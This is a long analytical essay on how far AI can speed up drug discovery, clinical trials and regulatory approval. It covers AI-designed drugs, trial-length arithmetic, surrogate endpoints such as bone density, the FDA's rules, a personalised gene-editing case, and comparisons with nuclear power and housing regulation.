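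Moderna and Merck use AI to tailor their cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, to each patient. Laboratories sequence the patient's tumour, and an algorithm chooses up to 34 of its mutations that the immune system is likely to recognise. Moderna then makes the vaccine, and the patient also receives Merck's existing immunotherapy, Keytruda. The companies have announced that a Phase III trial of the combination met its endpoints for survival without the cancer returning and survival without it spreading to distant parts of the body.

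Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they see it as a way to make decisions for individual patients, not as drug development. Their view has some merit, because people invented the vaccine technology and Keytruda without the algorithm. Still, each patient needs a different vaccine, and sorting through every tumour's mutations by hand would be far too slow to treat many people. AI may therefore be essential to the treatment without being the main reason it works.

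The benefit of AI depends less on whether a drug is called AI-designed than on what would have happened without AI. Zasocitinib's designers might have reached a similar molecule a year or two later with older methods. AI would deserve far more credit for finding a cause of Alzheimer's that people had missed for decades, even if chemists then designed the drug by hand.

### The 2026 assessment

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, calls the evidence that AI has had an impact on patients "disappointingly limited". The chemist Andreas Bender led the review, and Scannell was one of his co-authors.

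Another co-author explains the reasoning in Shaywitz (2026), *AI in Drug R&D*. The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of development, and found that raising the success rate around Phase II would help most. Yet much AI research looks for molecules that bind to a target, because more data are available for that task. Public databases list more than a million such biologically active molecules, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. A drug must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid serious side effects and change the course of the disease.

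Large datasets do not necessarily solve this. The same experiment can give different results in two laboratories because of details that nobody thought important, so combining their data may mislead a model. The review's supplement gives an example of another danger. When researchers looked for chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds from others, parts of sugar rings ranked highest. This was because many of the bitter compounds in the dataset were natural products, which often contain sugar rings for other reasons, and not because sugars explain bitterness in general.

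The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe was also doubtful in his commentary on the review. According to Primack and Rychlewski, he wrote that researchers do not know how to clean and sort cellular data well enough for AI, or even whether that is possible.

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, expects AI to transform human health eventually but agrees about the main obstacle. Shaywitz reports her argument that AI has become good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. Just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the industry's 2024 pipeline, and the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen sharply. Koller wants researchers to measure how human cells and tissues respond to many more changes, so that AI has relevant data to learn from.

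But researchers may not need to understand a disease fully. Trefethen and Dattani point out that Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. Researchers also found the diabetes drug metformin and the first antidepressants by observing what drugs did, rather than by first choosing a target in the body. Shaywitz accepts that an AI might find a pattern that predicts which patients will benefit, even if nobody can explain it. But someone would still have to compare the predictions with what happened to patients.

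### Does the record tell us much about future AI?

Advocates can reply that these drugs came from older and much narrower systems. Insilico chose rentosertib's target and designed the molecule well before its Phase IIa trial began in June 2023, so the trial is weak evidence of what the best general-purpose models of 2026 can do. Any AI-derived drug now in Phase III is the product of systems from several years ago. Amodei's forecast also concerns future AI that could direct most of the research, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* emphasises, so a poor record before such AI arrives does not refute it.

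This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the Phase II results. It is a weaker answer to Scannell and Koller, who think the main shortage is of measurements that predict what happens in people. Even a much better model could not supply those measurements by reasoning alone.

Amodei himself told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science. Better models would remove the first obstacle and might help with the other two, but laboratories would also have to change how they work.

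That could take a long time. Scannell suspects that many AI drug companies are like the American factories that first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, a comparison he borrows from Shaywitz. Productivity barely improved at first. The large gains came over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. The comparison partly supports the advocates, because a small effect today would not rule out a large one later, but it gives them little reason to expect a large effect within ten years.

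In October 2026, Anthropic said that it had partnerships with six organisations developing medicines and had begun its own programmes, some for rare childhood diseases, but most of this work had not reached human trials (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). The early results concern research rather than treatment. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports from a company event that Anthropic's software took minutes to spot a viral contamination that a university team had missed for a year.

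The Phase II success rate of drugs whose targets newer AI has chosen would be much better evidence. If the usual rate is 40%, about 50 completed trials would give a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Those results are probably several years away, because the drugs first have to go through laboratory tests and Phase I.

### What drug company executives expect

A technology executive told Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. Leiden called this "complete BS", according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. He said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own.

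The test is useful evidence against companies' promises of drugs at the press of a button. It is less informative about how useful AI is as a research tool, because no chemist produces a working drug alone either. It also does not show how later models would perform.

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, is more optimistic. He thinks AI could cut the time it takes to turn a finished candidate into an approved drug from about twelve years to seven or eight, The Decoder reports. About 40% of that time is spent waiting for information and running operations. He expects AI to reduce this part sharply, while the time that animals, cells and patients take to respond would change little. Removing the whole 40% would leave about seven years, so his estimate assumes that AI removes nearly all of it.

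He also thinks success rates could double from 8% to 16%, mainly through better safety predictions and better-designed molecules. He thinks the hardest problem is still knowing whether a target is the right one for the disease. Doubling the success rate would produce twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates, the largest improvement in decades, but it would make up for only one of the almost seven halvings between 1950 and 2010.

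## How short could clinical trials become?

Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through human trials and review in about a year, instead of the typical ten or so today. Critics reply that better drugs would not make volunteers enrol sooner or slow diseases progress faster. How much trials can be shortened depends mostly on the size of the drug's effect and how long the disease takes to harm people.

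### Success rate, speed and size of effect

In his 2024 essay, Amodei accepted that bureaucracy delays trials but argued that much of the delay occurs because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

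The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. In the interview transcript Patel suggests it, but Amodei had used the same figure in his essay. She mainly objects that Amodei confuses a trial's success rate with its speed. If AI raised the success rate from about 10% to 90%, companies would run far fewer failed trials, but for each successful one they would still have to enrol patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results.

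She is right about success rates, but Amodei's argument is about the size of a drug's effect. A drug that is almost certain to work may still help only slightly, and its trial then has to be long, whereas a large effect can be shown with less evidence.

Teslo also distinguishes validation trials from learning trials. Large Phase III trials mostly confirm that a drug works and is safe, while small early trials mostly help researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Developers train most of today's drug-design AI on data from cells and animals, so Teslo doubts that it can produce drugs that are nearly certain to succeed until researchers run many more learning trials. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, she adds that these trials need to collect better data.

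A reader's comment at Asimov Press objects that an AI as smart as the best researchers would need no more data than they do. It might also find faster ways to get data, such as very accurate simulations or lab-grown organs, and become 99% certain that a cure would work in people. But regulators would need a reason to believe that figure. If 300 drugs in a row worked as the AI predicted, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such predictions would fail. Good predictions might therefore eventually replace some trials, but only after hundreds of trials had checked them. Until then, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) puts it, a prediction is not the same as evidence that a drug will help patients.

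### Where the time goes

Before a trial can enrol anyone, hospitals have to agree to take part. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* found that 150 site openings took a median of 234 days, ranging from 74 to 657, and that the median for Phase III was 250. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial at four children's hospitals in which an average of 64 weeks passed between the company's first contact and the first patient. Contract and budget negotiations took up most of that time. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* lists similar causes of delay in US cancer trials, along with repeated local reviews and staff shortages.

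Recruitment takes longer still, at 16.3 months in 2025. Trials have also become more complicated. According to Tufts University figures in a Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative slide deck (CTTI, 2026), the number of procedures in a trial rose from 187 to 301 and the number of sites from 65 to 106, while the number of patients rose only from 597 to 737. Yet *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) found that most studies enrolled more patients than planned and finished sooner than expected. Companies seem to plan for slow recruitment.

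The time needed to treat patients and measure outcomes varies most. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. In patients whose cancer had spread, researchers tracked survival for a median of 12.8 months, and the whole trial took three years. In patients with early-stage cancer, the median follow-up was 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years.

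Analysis can be quick. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech applied for US authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after announcing their final results. Regulatory review took a median of six months for the cancer drugs studied in *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*.

A more effective drug mainly shortens the wait for outcomes. It can also shorten recruitment, because the trial needs fewer patients, but it does little to speed up site set-up or review.

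### How many events a trial needs

In many trials, researchers wait for a set number of events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths. The number depends on the hazard ratio, HR, which is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

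Suppose 10,000 patients start on the same day, half of them take the drug, and 2% of untreated patients have an event each year. If the drug cuts the risk by 20%, the untreated group will have about 100 events a year and the treated group about 80. The trial needs about 630 events, so it takes three and a half years. If the drug halves the risk, the trial needs only about 65 events and reaches them in five months.

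| Cut in risk | Events needed | Time with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 15 years |
| 20% | 630 | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 247 | 17 months |
| 50% | 65 | 5 months |
| 80% | 12 | 5 weeks |

This strongly supports Amodei's claim that weak drugs make trials slow. However, patients do not all start on the same day. If sites take 250 days to open, patients then enrol evenly over 16.3 months, and review takes six months, a trial of the drug that cuts risk by 20% takes about 64 months in total. A trial of the drug that halves the risk takes about 27 months. It reaches its 65th event before enrolment finishes, and site set-up and review take up just over half of the 27 months. The company would also have to run Phases I and II first.

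Competition from existing drugs can cancel out much of the gain, because each improvement in medicine makes the next one harder to prove. Suppose doctors already have a drug that prevents half of all events, and a company wants to show that its new drug prevents 60%. The event rates are then 1% and 0.8% a year, and a trial of the same 10,000 patients would take seven years to show the difference.

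A short trial may also miss side effects. If a drug caused one extra stroke per 1,000 patients each year, 5,000 people who took it for five months would have about two extra strokes, too few to notice. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its effectiveness goals in a programme of more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. AI might predict some of these problems, but a drug's large benefit does not by itself make its rare harms easier to find.

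The *Appraisal* found that cancer drugs matched to particular groups of patients took a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. That is nearly three years less, but still almost five years. Matching probably helps because it selects the patients who respond best. Review took about six months for both groups. The fastest example in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* is adagrasib, a cancer drug that spent 2.9 years in clinical development, compared with a median of 7.2 years for the rare-disease drugs in the study.

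### The COVID-19 vaccines

At least one vaccine has gone from its first human trial to authorisation in under a year. Moderna gave its COVID-19 vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and US regulators authorised it for emergency use nine months later. Pfizer and BioNTech's large trial began in July 2020 and had more than 43,000 participants. By the final analysis, 170 of them had fallen ill with COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group.

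The vaccine's large effect was only one reason for the speed. The virus was spreading so fast that enough participants fell ill within a few months to show whether the vaccine worked. Volunteers were plentiful, companies overlapped the phases of testing, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. AI might make large effects possible for many other drugs, but it would not automatically create these other conditions. A hundred large trials at once would also compete for the same clinics and volunteers.

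Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the vaccines in about two months. People received the two doses three or four weeks apart, so this would have left about a month to see whether the vaccine protected them. Regulators would have had to rely mainly on early safety data and antibody levels, which are a substitute for measuring protection directly. That might have been a risk worth taking in a pandemic. Amodei told Patel that even after authorisation, it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone.

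### Osteoporosis and bone density

A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that researchers accept in place of the outcome patients care about. Using one can greatly shorten trials for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones.

Researchers have an unusually good animal model of osteoporosis. When they remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone in much the same way as a woman after menopause. According to Teslo, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, even though more than 10 million Americans have the disease.

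The main reason is that counting fractures is expensive. Even women at high risk break bones fairly rarely, so a Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. These trials are Teslo's best evidence that good drug candidates are not enough. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's argument about very strong drugs, but newer osteoporosis drugs have to compete with treatments that already prevent many fractures.

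Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and in 2013 researchers in a project called SABRE set out to show that it could replace fractures as a trial endpoint. They gathered data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, run by about 15 companies, according to UCSF. *Proxy Praxis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes how the researchers spent years finding the data and negotiating access to it. The project had about $2 million, a tiny fraction of what one fracture trial costs. No single company had much reason to pay more, because all its competitors could use the result.

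On December 19, 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted their case and qualified total hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for Phase III trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. The decision came 12 years after the project began and about seven years after the team submitted its first formal proposal. In July 2025 the FDA had already allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density in its Phase III trial.

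IFP estimated that trials could shrink to between 500 and 1,000 patients, cost less than $100 million and last under 18 months. The 18-month figure looks too optimistic, because the FDA accepted the change in bone density after 24 months as the measure. The new endpoint therefore makes trials much cheaper and smaller, but they will still take at least two years.

Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1990s, a trial found that fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures, because the new bone was more brittle. IFP regards fluoride as an exception, since most osteoporosis drugs work through the body's normal process of replacing bone. An AI that invented new kinds of treatment might produce more such exceptions, and researchers would then have to check again whether the surrogate predicts patients' outcomes.

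### Why ageing remains hard

A treatment for ageing could work extremely well and still show little effect at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing, so that the risk doubled every 16 years from the start of treatment. After one year, the death rate would be only 4% lower among treated people than among untreated people, and after five years it would be about 20% lower. A trial of 10,000 people whose death rate began at 2% a year would take more than six years to detect the benefit. If the drug slowed ageing by only a tenth, the trial would take about 16 years.

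Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing the drug in much older people, who die at a higher rate. With a starting death rate of 10% a year, the trial of the stronger drug would take about four years. But a drug that prevents damage might do less for people who already have a lot of it, whereas a treatment that reversed ageing could show a benefit quickly.

The biological marker of ageing that Amodei hopes for would let researchers judge a treatment much sooner, but bone density shows how difficult it could be to validate such a marker. The SABRE team could compare changes in density with fractures across 52 existing trials. Nobody has a comparable set of trials in which drugs slowed human ageing, so researchers would first have to run some and wait for deaths or serious illness. IFP thinks validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the present system. *A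 mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that feedback from human bodies takes years to decades, however intelligent the AI is.

AI could shorten this by finding several promising markers at once and measuring all of them in the same trials. It might also find old blood samples from people whose later health is on record. These samples could show which markers predict death, but not whether a drug that changes one of those markers also delays death.

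### Trial length and private investment

Long trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so every extra year of testing leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. In the prostate cancer example, a private company paid for the three-year trial and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year one.

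Budish and colleagues tested whether this was part of a wider pattern, using records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They found fewer trials for groups of patients with a better chance of survival, and the drop was steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned.

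This could have happened because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat. To test this explanation, the researchers compared blood cancers with other cancers. Doctors can quickly see from blood and bone marrow whether a leukaemia treatment is working. In the researchers' data, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. The gap disappeared for the deadliest cancers, whose trials are short with or without a surrogate. That makes it less likely that the gap exists because blood cancers are easier to study.

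From this comparison, they estimate that cutting one year from the time to market would raise research investment by 7% to 23%, and that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long development times. Both estimates are rough, and for the second they assume that extra research would have improved survival as much as it did for blood cancers.

If AI improved every drug candidate but left trial lengths unchanged, companies would still have a reason to favour diseases whose trials give quick results. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) also cites China as evidence that faster trials matter. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug makers' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. China's drug industry has changed in many other ways over that time, so the cancer study is better evidence.

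### When a working drug does not pay

A company may decline to test or sell a drug even when the science is promising. In *F Cancer*, Marcus quotes the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky on new antibiotics, which doctors have to use sparingly so that bacteria do not become resistant. The better an antibiotic treats resistant infections, the more reason doctors have to save it for emergencies, and the less its maker earns. AI could make antibiotics much cheaper to discover, but sales might still be too low to cover the cost of trials.

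Javorsky's other example is tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to produce. Its patent had only a few years left, so further investment was hard to justify. Teslo adds Adaptimmune, which brought two treatments for rare cancers to market and then struggled to survive because of their development costs. She also describes a baby known as KJ, whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. His doctors know how to make similar treatments for other children, but manufacturing costs, which regulation partly drives up, are an obstacle.

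Governments could solve part of this problem by paying companies to keep an antibiotic available, even if doctors rarely use it. Philanthropists could pay for trials of drugs whose patents have expired. AI could also help by lowering manufacturing costs or allowing smaller trials, but someone would still have to pay for a product that earns little.

### What AI has shortened so far

AI's clearest measured savings, such as Insilico's faster search for drug candidates, come before human trials begin. Teslo says AI can already help companies draft regulatory documents, choose trial sites, match patients to trials and manage data, but she expects only small gains unless the rules change.

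Few of these tools are in regular use. Bain & Company's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports a survey in which an average of 28% of pilot projects went into production, and describes the improvements as incremental and isolated. There was no overall gain across the industry, since enrolment and total development time both grew in 2025. AI may have sped up individual steps while trials became more complicated, but patients would not yet be getting new treatments sooner.

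Much more time could be saved without any change in biology. In the earlier example of a drug that halves the risk, the trial would take about 17 months instead of 27 if better software and simpler contracts cut site set-up from 250 days to 60 and halved the enrolment period. The regulator's review would take up six of those 17 months.

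## How can regulation keep a working technology from people?

Governments regulate drugs, power stations, aircraft and buildings because these can hurt people who cannot judge the risks. The rules can also delay a technology that works, make it too expensive to sell, or ban it. A law-abiding superintelligent AI would have to follow them too.

### How rules slow a technology down

Companies can sell most products without asking permission, and courts or regulators step in if the products do harm. But new drugs, reactors and airliners need approval first. The developer has to pay for years of tests before earning anything, and people go without the product in the meantime even if it works.

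Many projects also need the consent of several bodies, any of which can refuse. An American drug trial can begin only if the FDA does not object, an ethics board approves and each hospital signs a contract. If a project needs ten independent approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each one, it has a 35% chance of going ahead. Raising each chance to 95% would raise the overall chance to 60%.

Some compliance costs stay the same however few people benefit. A $5 million safety study adds $5 per person to the cost of treating a million patients, but $500,000 per person if there are only ten. Paperwork can likewise take as much time for one patient as for many. Persuasion's *Medical Research Is Hopelessly Caught in Red Tape* describes how Paul Conyngham, an AI entrepreneur in Sydney, used AI to help design a personalized cancer vaccine for his dog. He said the red tape was harder than creating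 the vaccine, and that he spent two hours a night for three months on a 100-page ethics application. AI could now draft most of such an application, but it could not remove the cost of any tests the ethics board requires.

Liability can drive a product off the market even after approval. In the 1980s, American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, and some companies stopped producing it. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without their families having to prove the company was at fault.

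### Visible harm and unseen delay

A regulator who approves a dangerous drug can expect news stories about the victims. If the regulator delays a good drug, people die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Critics argue that this makes regulators too cautious. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin in 1982, later wrote that his supervisor did not want to approve it after only four months, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

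Patients can sometimes draw attention to delays in drug approval. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases. People who do not yet know they will fall ill cannot organise in this way.

A simple decision rule is to approve a drug when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Let p be the probability that the drug works, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it does not. The regulator should approve it when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when

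p > H / (H + B)

If the possible benefit B and the possible harm H are equal, the drug needs a better than 50% chance of working. A regulator who gives visible harm w times its true weight replaces H with wH. If w is 5, the required probability rises from 50% to 83%. For a deadly disease where the possible benefit is four times the possible harm, the same weighting raises it from 20% to 56%.

The regulator can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 500 deaths a year. Patients would use it for up to twelve years, and a two-year trial would show whether it works. On average, approving the drug now and never testing it would save 8,400 lives, while waiting for the trial would save 8,000. A regulator who counted each death caused by the drug as five deaths would value immediate approval at 3,600 lives and would therefore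 wait.

The best policy in this example is to approve the drug now, run the trial anyway and withdraw the drug if it fails. This policy would save 9,400 lives on average, but the trial is harder to run in practice because patients who can already get a drug have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug approval should be for different diseases. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They found the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, for which the usual standard was slightly too lax. The exact figures depend on how much harm they assumed a useless drug would do, but a single standard for all diseases is unlikely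 to be right.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. This is good evidence that reviews had been too slow, but it does not show that the FDA should have required less evidence from companies.

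In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency would stop requiring two trials for standard drug reviews (AP, 2026). At the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. The change is easier to justify for pancreatic cancer than for prostate cancer, by Isakov and colleagues' calculation.

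### Baby KJ

KJ Muldoon was born in the summer of 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which affects about one person in 1.3 million. His liver lacked a working enzyme needed to break down protein safely, so ammonia built up in his blood and could have damaged his brain or killed him. Within six months, a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed and made a treatment for him alone. It used base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny particles of fat carried the editor to his liver, where a short piece of RNA guided it to the faulty letter.

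The FDA allowed the treatment a week after the team applied, according to La Nación's *Esta podría ser la historia médica más importante de la década*, and KJ received his first dose in February 2025. *CRISPR Technology* reports that afterwards he could eat more protein, needed less medication and got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. With one patient and no comparison group, doctors cannot measure exactly how much the treatment helped.

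Regulators did not hold up KJ's treatment. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* explains that they allowed it under an exception for a single patient. AP notes that developers cannot profit under this exception, so companies have no financial reason to treat the next child.

The next child will usually need a different drug, too. Of the 3.6 million American babies born each year, only about three would have CPS1 deficiency, and they may have different mutations. The team could keep most of KJ's treatment and replace only the guide RNA, but the FDA would normally require a separate trial for each new version, according to Scientific American. Fyodor Urnov of the Innovative Genomics Institute described the traditional rule as one mutation, one gene, one disease, one product and one application. Teslo points out that manufacturing costs are another obstacle.

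### New rules for personalized treatments

In November 2025 the FDA announced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments for diseases with too few patients for an ordinary trial. KJ's doctors planned to use it to test treatments for related disorders involving any of seven genes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn and CHOP will test gene therapy for rare diseases* (2025). Under draft guidance the FDA issued in February 2026, developers would have to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on it, and compare treated patients' results with good records of how untreated people fare.

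EveryONE Medicines, which developed personalized drugs, announced in March 2026 that it would close. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* cites an anonymous source who said the reason was that each drug would still need its own application, prepared from scratch. The company had hoped for something closer to a British pilot scheme, in which regulators approve a process for testing and making drugs and then require less paperwork for each drug that uses it.

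On October 27, 2026 the FDA proposed a similar idea for gene editing. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that one licence could cover many versions of a treatment, within limits that the company proposes and supports with clinical data. The company could usually add a new version after laboratory tests, without another clinical trial. The proposal, which was still a draft in November, covers only diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene, and all versions must make the same kind of edit.

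These changes could greatly reduce the cost per patient. Kiran Musunuru, one of the scientists who helped develop KJ's treatment, expects that the time to make a new treatment will fall from six months to three or four, partly because the FDA will accept some of KJ's safety data. But someone still has to pay for the trials. In July the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) announced a federal award of up to $38.9 million over five years, which will fund trials in four groups of rare liver-related disorders.

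### Early trials in China, Australia and the United States

A Phase I trial can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since "up to" describes the slowest American trials. Teslo and Amol Punjabi, quoted in Hanania's *Americans Should Celebrate China's Biotech Revolution*, estimate that a small study led by a hospital doctor takes about six months to start in China and eighteen months or more in the United States.

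Much of the American delay in starting first human trials comes before and after the official review. The FDA has 30 days to object to a trial, which is shorter than China's fast track of 30 working days, or about six weeks. But companies do not know exactly what the FDA needs, so they send too much data to avoid a refusal, and the application can run to thousands of pages. They then have to wait for ethics boards and hospital contracts.

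Chinese doctors can start some studies of cell and gene therapies with only local scientific and ethical approval, as Stern explains in *Clinical Trial Abundance, Made in China*. Carvykti, a treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a blood cancer, first reached patients this way. In Australia, companies can begin dosing volunteers within five to six weeks, without the national regulator first reviewing the study data, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026). The FDA can generally accept data from either country.

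Some of China's advantage has little to do with regulation. Mondaq reports that hospitals there can enrol patients two to three times faster, because many patients have not yet had other treatments. Australia also refunds 43.5% of research spending through the tax system.

In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot program to speed up first human trials. Companies will work with an experienced research institution on their applications and send each part to the FDA as they finish it, so reviewers can point out problems early. The FDA expects to choose eight to ten company-institution pairs by December 18 (Mondaq, *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*, 2026). The agency has suggested that clearer early requirements could save 6 to 12 months. The legal standards stay the same (National Law Review, *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval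 Times*).

A year is a modest saving on a drug that takes ten years to develop. The saving would be larger if researchers needed several early trials in a row to improve a treatment, since they would save time on each one.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial of a vaccine, researchers infect volunteers on purpose rather than waiting for them to catch the disease, as they would in an ordinary trial. They therefore need far fewer people and get an answer within weeks. The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 after a trial in which 134 volunteers drank cholera bacteria. The vaccine was 90% effective ten days after vaccination.

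Some scientists proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020, and thousands of people volunteered. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable treatment and knew little about the long-term effects. British researchers did not infect the first of their 36 volunteers until March 2021, three months after regulators had authorised the first vaccines, and their study did not test a vaccine.

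It is uncertain how much time an earlier challenge trial would have saved, because the ordinary trials were already quick. Researchers would also have had to produce a suitable dose of the virus, and results in healthy young volunteers might not have applied to older people. Challenge trials could save much more time for a disease that spreads slowly, especially if AI supplied dozens of vaccines to compare.

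### Nuclear power

Nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, according to Our World in Data. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Yet the United States has finished very few reactors since the 1990s, mainly because they became so expensive.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), which covers five decades of American construction, attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

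Regulation is difficult to separate from these other causes, because a rule that changes during construction can also leave workers waiting. But the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show that a licence does not prevent delays and rising costs. Regulators licensed them in 2012, and they entered service years late, in 2023 and 2024, after the plant's cost had risen from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Builders had started before the design was complete, and the reactor company, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Nuclear costs have risen less in other countries, and in South Korea they fell for long periods, so nuclear power is not inevitably expensive.

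An AI could help by finishing the design before construction starts and planning the work better. Simpler rules would save more if regulators and builders also kept to one design, so that they did not have to settle the same questions again for each new plant.

### Supersonic flight and housing

The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it also banned quiet supersonic aircraft, and companies had little reason to develop them. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. In June 2025 the president ordered regulators to lift the ban and set a noise limit instead.

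Supersonic airliners faced high costs as well as the US ban on supersonic flight over land. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, used a lot of fuel and needed very high fares, and its sales never covered the cost of developing it. Better engineering might reduce these costs, but no design could have opened supersonic routes across the United States until the rule changed.

Housing is Teslo's main example of a problem that technology has not solved. People have known how to build homes for centuries, yet London has a severe shortage, which she blames on planning rules, environmental regulation and local opposition. A reform in Auckland, New Zealand, supports her argument. In 2016 the city allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) found strong evidence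 that this increased construction, although critics dispute how much of the increase would have happened anyway. Builders used much the same methods before and after.

### What testing protects

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before companies withdrew it. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly refused to approve it without better safety data, so the United States avoided most of the harm. In 1962 Congress began to require evidence that drugs worked, not only that they were safe.

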